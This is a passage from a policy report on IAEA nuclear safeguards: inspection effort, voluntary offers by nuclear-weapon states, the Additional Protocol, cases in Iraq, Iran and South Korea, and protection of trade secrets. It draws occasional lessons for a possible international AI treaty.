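Even that date is in doubt. In May 2026 the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant is, said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), but the national government said the deadline had not changed.

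If JNFL keeps to its plan, it will separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that output should reach 3.2 tonnes in the financial year starting in April 2030. At that rate, with a 1 per cent measurement error, the smallest detectable loss would be about 106 kilograms, or 13 significant quantities. An adjoining factory should begin turning plutonium into reactor fuel in the same year.

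The latest delays come from safety reviews rather than a dispute over inspections. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority spent much of the time questioning JNFL's model of the ground beneath the plant, which the company needs for earthquake-resistant design, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The delays are therefore weak evidence of whether a private company will accept safeguards, but they mean that inspectors have not yet had to account for plutonium at a plant of this size in full commercial operation under a comprehensive agreement.

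### Inspection effort and cost

INFCIRC/153 limits the days inspectors can spend on routine inspections in a country, based on its plants and the material they handle. Each large reactor adds up to 50 inspector-days a year. A factory that ships 900 tonnes of natural uranium adds about 104. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium adds about 2,680, enough for nine inspectors to work there full time. Under a comprehensive agreement, the limit rises with each new nuclear plant, whereas the yearly cap on chemical inspections is fixed.

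The IAEA normally inspects less than it is allowed to, partly because INFCIRC/153 requires it to keep inspections to the minimum needed to be effective. Teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) criticize this restraint and link it to the agency's other role of promoting nuclear energy. The rule may be one reason commercial operators accept inspectors readily.

The IAEA's field work has hardly grown in recent years. The agency made roughly 3,000 verifications in 2025, about as many as in 2018 and 2024, even though the number of nuclear facilities and other locations it visited rose, by its own count, from just over 1,300 in 2024 to more than 1,400 in 2025. In almost every state where the agency applied its revised method of planning inspections, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA says the method had to work within existing resources, and it expects remote equipment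 and better random selection to make up the difference.

The IAEA spent roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the mid-2020s, not counting voluntary contributions from members. That is nearly five times what OPCW members approved for verification in 2026. The IAEA total works out at a little over €50,000 per field verification, but it also covers laboratories, equipment, satellite images and headquarters staff.

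The IAEA and the inspected state each pay their own costs. The agency pays for its inspectors and for any extra measurements or samples they request, and it normally buys its own cameras and seals. The company usually bears the cost of keeping the ledger, measuring its material and stopping production to take inventory, unless its government helps.

INFCIRC/153 contains no general right to compensation for lost production. The IAEA reimburses a state or company for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific request only if it agreed to do so beforehand. Inspectors must avoid delaying a plant's construction or operation, so companies try to schedule stocktaking for when the plant would already be idle. At a power reactor, this is usually during the refuelling shutdown, when the operator has to open the core anyway.

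## Inspections in the nuclear-weapon states by voluntary offer

Kansai Electric must let IAEA inspectors count the fuel at Mihama 3 because Japan has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A company that runs a similar reactor in the United States or China may never see an inspector. These two countries, which lead in AI, are among the five nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects civilian plants only because the government has offered them.

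### Why the treaty leaves out the five

Article III of the NPT requires each "non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept safeguards (quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*). This leaves out the five states that already had nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters mainly wanted to keep more countries from getting them. According to a history by David Fischer, cited in Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), nobody seriously proposed safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states for many years after the IAEA was founded in 1957.

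Some industrial states without nuclear weapons thought this was unfair to their companies. West Germany and Japan, which were building large civilian nuclear industries, were among the most worried. According to von Baeckmann's article *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, they objected that inspections would cost their companies money and that inspectors might learn trade secrets or details of confidential contracts, while American and British competitors would face neither problem.

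President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once the treaty's safeguards applied elsewhere, he would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. A news report from that week, in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, says the offer covered private as well as government activities. Two days after Johnson's speech, a British minister made a similar offer in the House of Commons.

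Johnson's offer did not change the treaty. President Carter later confirmed, in a text published by the American Presidency Project, that the United States had no obligation to accept safeguards on its peaceful nuclear work. The offer took 13 years to carry out. The US agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980, after the Senate approved it unanimously.

By then West Germany and Japan had joined the treaty. Both had signed it by early 1970 and ratified it in the mid-1970s, so they accepted inspections relying on a promise. Von Baeckmann, who advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, has no doubt that the offers helped to persuade some countries, and cites West Germany's declaration on signing. He had some interest in defending his agency's work, but the agreements support his account. The British one, for example, includes a stated wish to show other states that safeguards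 would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

### From a government's list to an inspection

Under a voluntary offer agreement, the government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects some or none of them. A company that owns a listed plant cannot take it off the list.

At a selected plant, the operator reports and admits inspectors much as Cameco does in Canada, because the agreements follow most of INFCIRC/153. The main difference is that the government can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards at any time after notifying the IAEA. So while inspectors in Japan can conclude that nobody has diverted material from peaceful use, those in the United States can conclude only that nobody has removed it from safeguards except as the agreement allows. The agreement allows the government to withdraw material for military use.

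Von Baeckmann gives four principles that the IAEA used when it selected facilities:

- It first covered material that a state had already promised to put under safeguards in some other agreement.
- It favoured plants with advanced designs, where inspectors could train and try out methods, and plants whose products competed internationally.
- Where a country had several similar plants, it tried to rotate among them so that no company carried the burden alone.
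- It kept costs as low as the purposes of the agreements allowed.

The first principle comes from a clause that suspends older safeguards agreements while the new one is in force. In return, the state must keep at least as much material of the same composition under safeguards as the older agreements would have covered.

In 1986 the IAEA inspected one US plant that made fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type. Von Baeckmann does not name the plant, but private companies owned all the American plants of this kind, so the inspected plant was privately owned.

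The factory was eligible because the United States had offered all its civilian facilities for inspection. The IAEA selected it largely under the second principle. The factory gave inspectors a modern plant to learn from, and its owner competed with fuel makers in countries that had to accept inspections. The United States and the IAEA then had to negotiate a facility attachment, which sets out how safeguards apply at one plant. The company's NRC licence required it to cooperate, and inspectors could compare its books with the uranium on site.

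Private ownership did not prevent any of these steps. The rotation principle could have given the owner some relief, because the IAEA could later move its inspectors to a competitor's factory. But the US government could have ended the inspections much sooner by withdrawing the uranium, whatever the company wanted.

### How the five agreements differ

The share of industry covered by the agreements varies widely by country. Hiroshima for Peace, a website backed by Hiroshima Prefecture, reports that the United States and the United Kingdom make all their civilian facilities eligible for inspection. France, Russia and China offer less.

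| State | In force since | What is eligible | Can the state withdraw material? | Selected facilities, with the year of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1980 | All civilian material and facilities, except those with direct national security significance | Yes, with prior notice | Two power reactors and a fuel factory (1986); material no longer needed for defence (2013) |
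| United Kingdom | August 1978; new agreement since the end of 2020 | All civilian material and facilities, except for national security reasons | Yes, with prior notice | Four facilities at two sites (2025) |
| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | Yes, with prior notice | A spent-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant (1986); plutonium covered by commercial contracts (2013) |
| Russia | June 1985, as the Soviet Union | Some power stations and research reactors on a government list | Yes, with prior notice | One power reactor and one research reactor (1986) |
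| China | September 1989 | Civilian facilities on a government list | Yes, under the terms of its agreement | One enrichment plant supplied by Russia (2013) |

The IAEA's duties vary too. The first British agreement and the French one gave the agency both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards. The American and Soviet agreements gave it only the right, so it could leave every eligible plant uninspected without breaching either agreement. France and China made their offers before they joined the NPT in 1992. Adams, a US State Department official, writes in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements* (2017) that few people understand how the five states' obligations differ.

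### How few facilities the IAEA selects

The IAEA applied safeguards at ten selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states in 2024, the same number as in 2023, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *ISCN Newsletter No.0344* (2025). Worldwide, 732 facilities were under safeguards that year. The five states operate roughly 250 power reactors, more than half of the world's total. Even if all ten selected facilities had been power reactors, inspectors would have covered only about 4 per cent of the five states' reactors.

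The number of selected facilities in 2025 is less certain, because a summary of the IAEA's 2025 findings by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority repeats the usual conclusion about them without giving a number. Britain had four, so if the total was still ten, the United States, France, Russia and China had six between them.

The number of facilities inspected has hardly changed in four decades. In 1986, before China had an agreement, the IAEA inspected nine facilities in the other four states. It spent about 900 person-days there and about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons, so roughly 11 per cent of its inspection effort went to the nuclear-weapon states. When governments first discussed the offers, some suggested that the IAEA should do between a fifth and a third of the work that full safeguards in these states would need. Von Baeckmann reports that the IAEA never did even that much.

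Money is the main reason. According to Arms Control Wonk, when Mohamed ElBaradei was Director General, from 1997 to 2009, the IAEA added safeguards in a nuclear-weapon state only if they brought a specific benefit or another member would pay. The United States, for instance, paid the agency to verify that workers were diluting highly enriched uranium into a form unsuitable for bombs.

Commercial contracts explain some of the other choices. Russia supplied China with two enrichment plants and required IAEA safeguards at one of them as a condition of the sale. Some customers who sent spent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing required safeguards on the separated plutonium in their contracts. In these cases a supplier or customer obtained inspections that the NPT did not require. The selected facilities are therefore a poor sample of the five states' industries, so inspectors could not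 use them to estimate what happens at the other plants.

### The United Kingdom after Euratom

Until the end of 2020, Euratom's inspectors worked alongside the IAEA's at British civilian plants. Hiroshima for Peace describes the agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA under which they did this.

Because it had decided to leave Euratom, Britain signed a new voluntary offer agreement and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in June 2018. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national nuclear regulator, took over domestic safeguards from Euratom on 31 December 2020. According to Hiroshima for Peace, ONR aimed to build a system as effective and as broad as Euratom's.

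According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, British regulations require every holder of civilian nuclear material to account for it, from operators of reactors and enrichment plants to universities and small businesses. The larger facilities contain 67 material balance areas. More than 130 smaller holders follow the same rules but can apply to report less.

ONR carried out 20 inspections in 2025 and asked for improvements after two of them. It also checked the operators' accounts and sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports, containing about half a million lines of data. The IAEA carried out 31 inspections, all at the four facilities it had designated.

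The IAEA therefore receives accounts for far more of the British industry than it inspects. It is still working with ONR to understand some differences between the records at British sites and the reports it receives. ONR says these differences come from converting domestic reports into the IAEA's format, because British regulations and the international agreement have different reporting requirements.

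Leaving Euratom weakened the outside check on the British government. ONR may be as thorough as Euratom's inspectors, but it is a British public body, so other countries have to trust Britain's own regulator for most plants. Only the IAEA's inspections of the selected facilities still give them a direct international check.

The choice of which sites to inspect also has to change when material moves. At Sellafield, a state-owned site in north-west England, staff will move plutonium from its present stores to a newer building, the Sellafield Product and Residue Store, after repackaging or treating some of it. If the IAEA had no right to inspect that building, it could no longer inspect the plutonium once it arrived. Britain and the IAEA have agreed to designate the store in time for the treatment plant to start work in 2028. The government must also report each year on any nuclear material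 it has withdrawn from safeguards.

### What the offers have achieved

The offers did little to equalize the burden on companies. Inspectors check a fuel factory in Japan every year, while an American competitor may go decades without an inspection. Rotation can spread inspections more fairly among companies in one country, but it cannot close the gap between countries when the IAEA selects only ten facilities.

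Other governments still complain about this. In 2010 the members of the NPT called for wider use of safeguards at peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, but only as far as the IAEA's resources allowed. At a meeting of the IAEA's Board in June 2013, one member urged the five states to offer more facilities, particularly their enrichment and reprocessing plants. At the same meeting, the Board failed to agree on the agency's budget for the following year.

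The agreements have been more useful for training inspectors and testing methods. At a British centrifuge plant, the IAEA developed a yes-or-no test for whether gas in the pipes contains highly enriched uranium. An inspector can use it without learning much about how the centrifuges work, which helps at any enrichment plant with commercial secrets. ONR reports that Urenco's site at Capenhurst in England now also has an IAEA centre of excellence for safeguards. This is good evidence that a company with private shareholders can help inspectors develop their methods.

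Inspections in the five states also help the IAEA track trade in nuclear material. If a British plant sends enriched uranium to Germany, the agency can compare the sender's records with the receiver's. The agreements were also useful diplomatically, because a nuclear-weapon state that wanted its own citizens to work as IAEA inspectors abroad could hardly refuse all inspections at home.

The agreements give little reassurance about what the five governments do with their material. Von Baeckmann concedes that inspections in these states make no direct contribution to non-proliferation. The inspections cover only a small fraction of each state's material, and the government can withdraw even that by sending a notice.

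### Whether so few inspections are enough

Critics object that inspectors cannot verify a national nuclear industry by visiting one or two plants. Inspectors who find nothing wrong at a selected reactor still learn nothing about a reprocessing plant elsewhere in the country. A government that wanted to use civilian plutonium for weapons could leave the plant off its list of sites offered for inspection or withdraw the material from safeguards.

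Defenders of the system can accept all of this and still argue that the missing inspections matter little. A country without nuclear weapons that diverted one significant quantity of plutonium might get its first bomb, but the nuclear-weapon states already have arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in figures reproduced by JAEA, estimated that the United States had 5,177 warheads and Russia had 5,459 at the start of 2025. One more warhead would make no practical difference to either. Both countries also have plants that make, or once made, material for weapons, so neither would have much reason to cheat at a power station.

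This is a good reason for the IAEA to send most of its inspectors elsewhere, but it does not apply equally to all five states. The institute put China's arsenal at 350 warheads in 2021 and 600 in 2025. A tonne of separated plutonium contains 125 significant quantities, so a civilian reprocessing plant could make a real difference to a country expanding its arsenal from that level.

The defence also depends on the NPT allowing the five states to keep making weapons material. It would fail under a treaty that limited those states, as an AI agreement that included the United States and China would. Governments have discussed a nuclear treaty of this kind since President Clinton proposed one in 1993. It would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, so inspectors would need to know whether civilian plants were supplying the military.

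The treaty and the governments' offers explain why inspections are so rare in the nuclear-weapon states much better than ownership of the plants does. Private companies run most American reactors, while state companies run those in France and Russia, and the IAEA inspects very few in any of the three. In Japan, it has access to the nuclear material of every private utility. Nationalizing American reactors would give the IAEA no new right to inspect them.

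Inspectors could use the same methods to count fuel at an American reactor as they use at Mihama 3. The difficulty would be the amount of work. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that applying safeguards to all nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states and in India, Israel and Pakistan, at about 875 locations, would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA's existing work required 8,200. Even a fifth of the estimated effort would have been 7,000 person-days, nearly as much as the agency was already doing worldwide.

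Better equipment might reduce these numbers, but governments would still have to pay. According to Arms Control Wonk, people in Vienna, where the IAEA is based, were suggesting in 2013 that inspections under a ban on producing weapons material might cost about three times the agency's existing safeguards budget. That could have meant more than $300 million a year. The IAEA already relied on voluntary contributions from a few wealthy members, led by the United States and other nuclear-weapon states. At the June 2013 Board meeting, the member that asked for more inspections in those states also warned that paying for safeguards this way threatened the agency's independence.

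## Access to undeclared commercial and research sites

By counting fuel and weighing uranium, inspectors can account only for material they know about. In Iraq in 1991, the IAEA found out how serious this limit was.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, about twice a year. They checked the research reactor fuel and found it all there, but they went only to the places where Iraq had declared material. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at plants Iraq had never declared, thousands of people were working on uranium enrichment and bomb design, using a lot of equipment from foreign suppliers.

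The programme became known after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which let inspectors search the whole country. In June a team photographed lorries carrying away huge magnets for separating uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted its enrichment work the following month.

Iraq's agreement covered hidden material in principle but gave inspectors few practical ways to look for it. The Iraqi government ran the programme, so private ownership of the sites did not contribute to the failure.

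Without needing a new agreement, the IAEA began taking environmental samples at places its inspectors could already enter, and asked states to send the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Wider access required new legal authority. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) begins its history of the talks in 1991. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the final text, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997.

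A state can choose whether to sign an Additional Protocol, but must obey it once it takes effect. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA. Brazil, which enriches uranium, is one of the 47.

### What a state must report about companies and universities

Enrichment Technology Company, a joint venture of Urenco and the French company Orano, makes centrifuges in Jülich, Germany. A company can make centrifuges without holding any uranium, so inspectors who only account for nuclear material might never visit its factory. Germany has to report where such a company works and on what scale under Article 2.a of the Additional Protocol.

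The duty applies to 15 activities listed in the protocol's first annex. They include making centrifuge parts, zirconium tubes for reactor fuel, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The Board can change the list on the advice of an expert group, and a change takes effect four months later. By comparison, adding Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took 20 months.

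A second annex lists equipment and materials, such as complete centrifuges and reactor vessels, whose export a state must report. Every three months, the exporting state tells the IAEA what its companies sold, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks.

States must also report some research that involves no nuclear material. A form from DAE Myanmar (2018), the country's atomic energy department, lists the fields:

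- conversion of nuclear material
- enrichment
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are low-power installations for studying chain reactions
- reprocessing
- processing of waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

The protocol leaves out "theoretical or basic scientific research", so a physicist probably doesn't have to report calculations of how laser light affects uranium atoms, but probably does have to report building a laser system for enrichment.

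Governments need national rules to collect this information. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2020) requires research institutions to declare each year's fuel-cycle research by 1 March of the following year, and then reports to the IAEA.

### The weaker duty on private research

The protocol treats research differently when the state neither pays for it nor controls it. The table quotes the two provisions.

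| | Article 2.a.(i) | Article 2.b.(i) |
|---|---|---|
| The state's duty | It "shall provide the Agency with a declaration" | It "shall make every reasonable effort to provide the Agency with the following information" |
| Whose research | Research "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state | Research "not funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state |
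| Where | Anywhere, including abroad | In the state's own territory |
| Fields | All seven in the list above | Enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of the waste described above |

A company that designed a reactor with its own money, no government involvement and no nuclear material on site would fall outside both provisions. If the company studied enrichment instead, Article 2.b would cover it. But a government that made a reasonable effort and still failed to find the company would not have broken the protocol. The negotiators presumably accepted this because a government may not know what every private laboratory is doing.

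The gap closes once a company brings in uranium. The comprehensive agreement then applies in full, whoever owns the laboratory.

A government can also require more of its companies than Article 2.b requires of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects these reports from American companies, has one form for fuel-cycle research with US government involvement and another for research without it. Licensing would probably go further. If a country allowed enrichment research only under a specific licence, the research would arguably count as "specifically authorized" and fall under the stronger duty in Article 2.a, even if the company were private.

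Most frontier AI developers pay for their own research, so a treaty that copied Article 2.b would apply the weaker duty to the companies it most needed to cover. Private research gets less scrutiny than state research in this case, and a supporter of nationalization could fairly cite that. But the difference comes from the wording governments chose, and an AI treaty could require governments to license large training runs and report every licence.

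### How a complementary access works

If engineers at a private company in Germany published a paper about a centrifuge part and Germany's declaration did not mention their work, IAEA staff might notice, because the agency compares declarations with scientific papers, trade data and satellite images.

The IAEA would first ask the German government to explain. It normally has to do this before requesting access over a question or inconsistency, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA could send written notice giving its reasons and listing what the inspectors planned to do. The inspectors would come during working hours, and German officials could accompany them.

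The grounds for a visit and the inspectors' powers depend on the kind of place.

| Place | Ground for the visit | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot grant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | A selective check that nothing is undeclared | 24 hours, or two hours during another inspection of the site | Look around, take swabs, measure radiation, attach seals | The protocol provides no alternative |
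| A reported laboratory or equipment maker elsewhere | A question or inconsistency in the state's information | 24 hours | Look around, take swabs, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay |
| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency in the state's information | 24 hours | Take swabs; look around and measure radiation only if the swabs do not settle the question | It must make the same effort, at a neighbouring place or by other means |

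In exceptional circumstances, the notice can be shorter than two hours. Such short notice suits a nuclear site where inspectors are already present. It would not apply to the German company if its offices were in an ordinary business park.

The IAEA is not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states report under the protocol. It could not inspect every laboratory in Germany in turn or pick laboratories at random, as the OPCW does with chemical plants. A private laboratory that raises no questions may therefore never be inspected.

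The terms in the last column of the table allow for constitutional limits on access. If an owner refused entry and a court declined to issue a warrant, the government would have to offer documents, samples from an adjacent site or something else useful. The government can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. The protocol sets no test for whether a government has tried hard enough, so a serious dispute would go to the Board.

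The five nuclear-weapon states accepted less than this. China's protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. The US protocol follows the model text but lets the government exclude activities with direct national security significance.

### What a swab can show

Inspectors take environmental samples at undeclared sites much as they do in centrifuge halls, by wiping benches, floors or ventilation ducts with cloths. Laboratories in the IAEA's network can isolate a particle about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and measure its isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in weight.

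The isotopes in uranium dust show whether someone has enriched the uranium. If a company has declared only natural uranium, a particle with 20 per cent uranium-235 needs an explanation. The dust is very hard to remove completely, so a swab can reveal work that ended years earlier.

A particle found at a site does not show who produced it, because dust travels on clothes and second-hand machinery. Inspectors therefore have to trace where the equipment came from. Finding no particles is weaker evidence than finding some, because inspectors may have swabbed the wrong surface. Inspectors at a data centre would have no obvious equivalent to swabbing, because a deleted training run leaves no such residue.

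The protocol also provides for sampling over a wide area, which might locate a secret plant from traces in air, water or soil. The IAEA can't use this method until its Board of Governors approves it.

### Special inspections

The IAEA has an older power to visit undeclared places. Under INFCIRC/153, it can seek a special inspection if it considers the state's information and its own routine inspections too little for it to do its job. It can use this power without an Additional Protocol, and at non-nuclear sites as well as nuclear ones.

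A special inspection is much more confrontational than a complementary access. It implies that ordinary safeguards have failed, and inspectors can enter additional places only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can declare the visit essential and urgent, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in.

In 1992 Romania's new government invited a special inspection to clarify work done under the old regime. Samples taken in North Korea that year suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, but inspectors never got into the two sites.

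The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection of any state since, so special inspections are as uncertain a deterrent as the OPCW's challenge inspections. Complementary access was meant to be ordinary enough for inspectors to use every year.

### How often inspectors go, and what they conclude

In 2018 the IAEA carried out 183 complementary accesses, compared with 2,195 inspections and 633 visits to check plant designs. About 130 states had protocols in force, so the average was about 1.4 complementary accesses per state.

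The IAEA uses the visits to help judge each country as a whole. It says it looks for undeclared steps towards a weapon mainly through complementary access and analysis at headquarters. If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

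For 2024, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 eligible states, including Morocco for the first time. The number was the same for 2025.

The broader conclusion means that inspectors looked for undeclared work and found no indication of it. It can't prove that a country has no secret laboratory, but it justifies much more confidence than Iraq's clean record in the 1980s, which covered only the material Iraq had declared.

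### Kalaye Electric, Iran, 2003

The Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran had the name of an ordinary company but belonged to Iran's atomic energy organization. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made centrifuge parts. Iran denied testing any centrifuges there with uranium; it would have had to declare such tests.

Inspectors saw part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but Iran did not let them take swabs until August. By then, workers had substantially altered the building. The swabs still revealed particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas as late as 2002.

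Iran allowed these visits voluntarily. Its comprehensive agreement gave inspectors no routine access to a workshop with no declared material, and it did not sign an Additional Protocol until 18 December 2003, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran could have kept the inspectors out unless the IAEA had demanded a special inspection. It probably let them in because it wanted to avoid referral to the Security Council.

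In 2005 the IAEA found that the evidence tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived on used centrifuge parts from abroad. The swabs had correctly exposed undeclared work with uranium, but they could not show by themselves that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

### South Korea's laboratories, 2004

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while submitting its first declaration, the government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. The material contained less than a millionth of the uranium-235 in a significant quantity.

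Further questions revealed that in the early 1980s, researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium and other staff had made about 150 kilograms of uranium metal without declaring it. Swabs the IAEA took in the late 1990s had already shown signs of the plutonium work.

South Korea should have reported all this years earlier under its comprehensive agreement, because the experiments used nuclear material. The IAEA had asked to see the laser laboratory before the protocol took effect, and the government refused. Once the protocol was in force, inspectors had a right of access to the rest of the institute's site as well as to the declared material. They arrived within about a week of the disclosure.

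In November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern about South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The quantities of nuclear material were tiny, and the IAEA had found no sign that the experiments continued. The agency later drew the "broader conclusion" for South Korea, which means it found that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities.

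The case is fairly good evidence that requiring fuller declarations can bring old violations to light. It also complicates the argument for nationalization. The government said that scientists at the state-owned institute had done the laser work without its knowledge. That claim was convenient for the government and hard to check, but if it was true, state ownership had not ensured that the government knew what was happening in the laboratory.

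### Three undeclared locations in Iran

In January 2016, Iran resumed applying its Additional Protocol provisionally, without ratifying it, as part of a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. This gave the IAEA its legal basis for complementary access at three places Iran had not declared.

Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, in February 2019. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused for months. According to Crisis Group, an organization that studies conflicts, Iran agreed on 26 August to allow the visits, and inspectors then took samples at one site and arranged to visit the other in September.

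Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three places. At Varamin, Iran had demolished the buildings about 16 years before the inspectors arrived. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025, Rafael Grossi said that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the locations and had not given technically credible answers. The IAEA concluded that the locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the nuclear material involved was still outside safeguards.

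Swabs can expose undeclared work many years later. But they could not show where Iran's uranium had gone, and only Iran could supply the missing records.

### Iran's withdrawal of access

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, after the United States had left the nuclear deal and restored sanctions. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no complementary access in the country since. They can also no longer monitor the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. Inspections of declared nuclear material continued under the comprehensive agreement.

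On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of that agreement for failing to cooperate on undeclared material. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

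Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed to new procedures in Cairo in September. On 11 November, it told the IAEA that it had received 11 inspections since late August. None was at a bombed site. On 20 November, the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full compliance, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

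American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium while the IAEA watched, according to a text published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. President Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later.

Before the attacks in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the uranium, but they no longer know where any of it is.

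Iran has told the IAEA that monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Its fear is reasonable, since foreign forces have twice bombed sites it had declared to inspectors. A state that expects such attacks may well decide that declaring a plant only helps its enemies find it. An AI treaty would face the same problem if rivals used declarations made under it to choose targets for sabotage.

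But complementary access ended more than four years before the attacks, so they do not explain why it ended. The attacks are also a poor reason for Iran to keep inspectors out of undamaged laboratories in Tehran, as it did again in 2026. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States cite the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents inspectors from returning even to the bombed plants.

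Iran's refusal has been enough to keep inspectors out. In September 2026, the IAEA's Board reported Iran's breach to the Security Council. Two months later, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the Bushehr power plant was the only place in Iran that inspectors had visited in the latest quarter.

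## How companies' trade secrets are protected

Iran shut out inspectors for political and military reasons, but companies more often worry that an inspector might leave with something a competitor would pay for.

### What a company could lose

The UK government tells companies with Schedule 2 chemicals to have certain documents ready for the OPCW, including drawings of pipes and instruments, standard operating procedures, sales invoices, and records of maintenance and raw material purchases.

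At an ink company that uses thiodiglycol, someone who read the operating procedures and raw material purchases would come close to knowing the recipe. The invoices would show who the customers are and perhaps the prices they pay. A rival would learn from the production volumes how much spare capacity the company has when both bid for a contract. An experienced engineer might also learn something from the shape of a reactor or the temperature on a control screen.

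A patent protects an invention that its owner has published, but many companies keep their processes secret instead. A single leak can destroy the advantage that secrecy gives them. Inspectors come from many countries, some with competing firms, and may later work in industry.

### From the declaration to the inspector's contract

The simplest protection is to collect less information. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to require only the information it needs, which helps explain why a phosgene producer reports its output as a broad range. INFCIRC/153 sets the same rule for the IAEA. It also lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them but not take them away.

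The OPCW classifies the confidential information it receives as restricted, protected or highly protected, and its staff can see commercially sensitive material only if their work requires it. At the end of an inspection in the UK, the company agrees on the classification of the preliminary report. The UK government recommends giving it the same level as the company's declaration.

Most documents stay at the plant. Inspectors work in a room that they lock and seal whenever it is empty. Before an inspection team leaves, British officials check that the team has erased its computer drives and is not taking any documents without the company's full consent.

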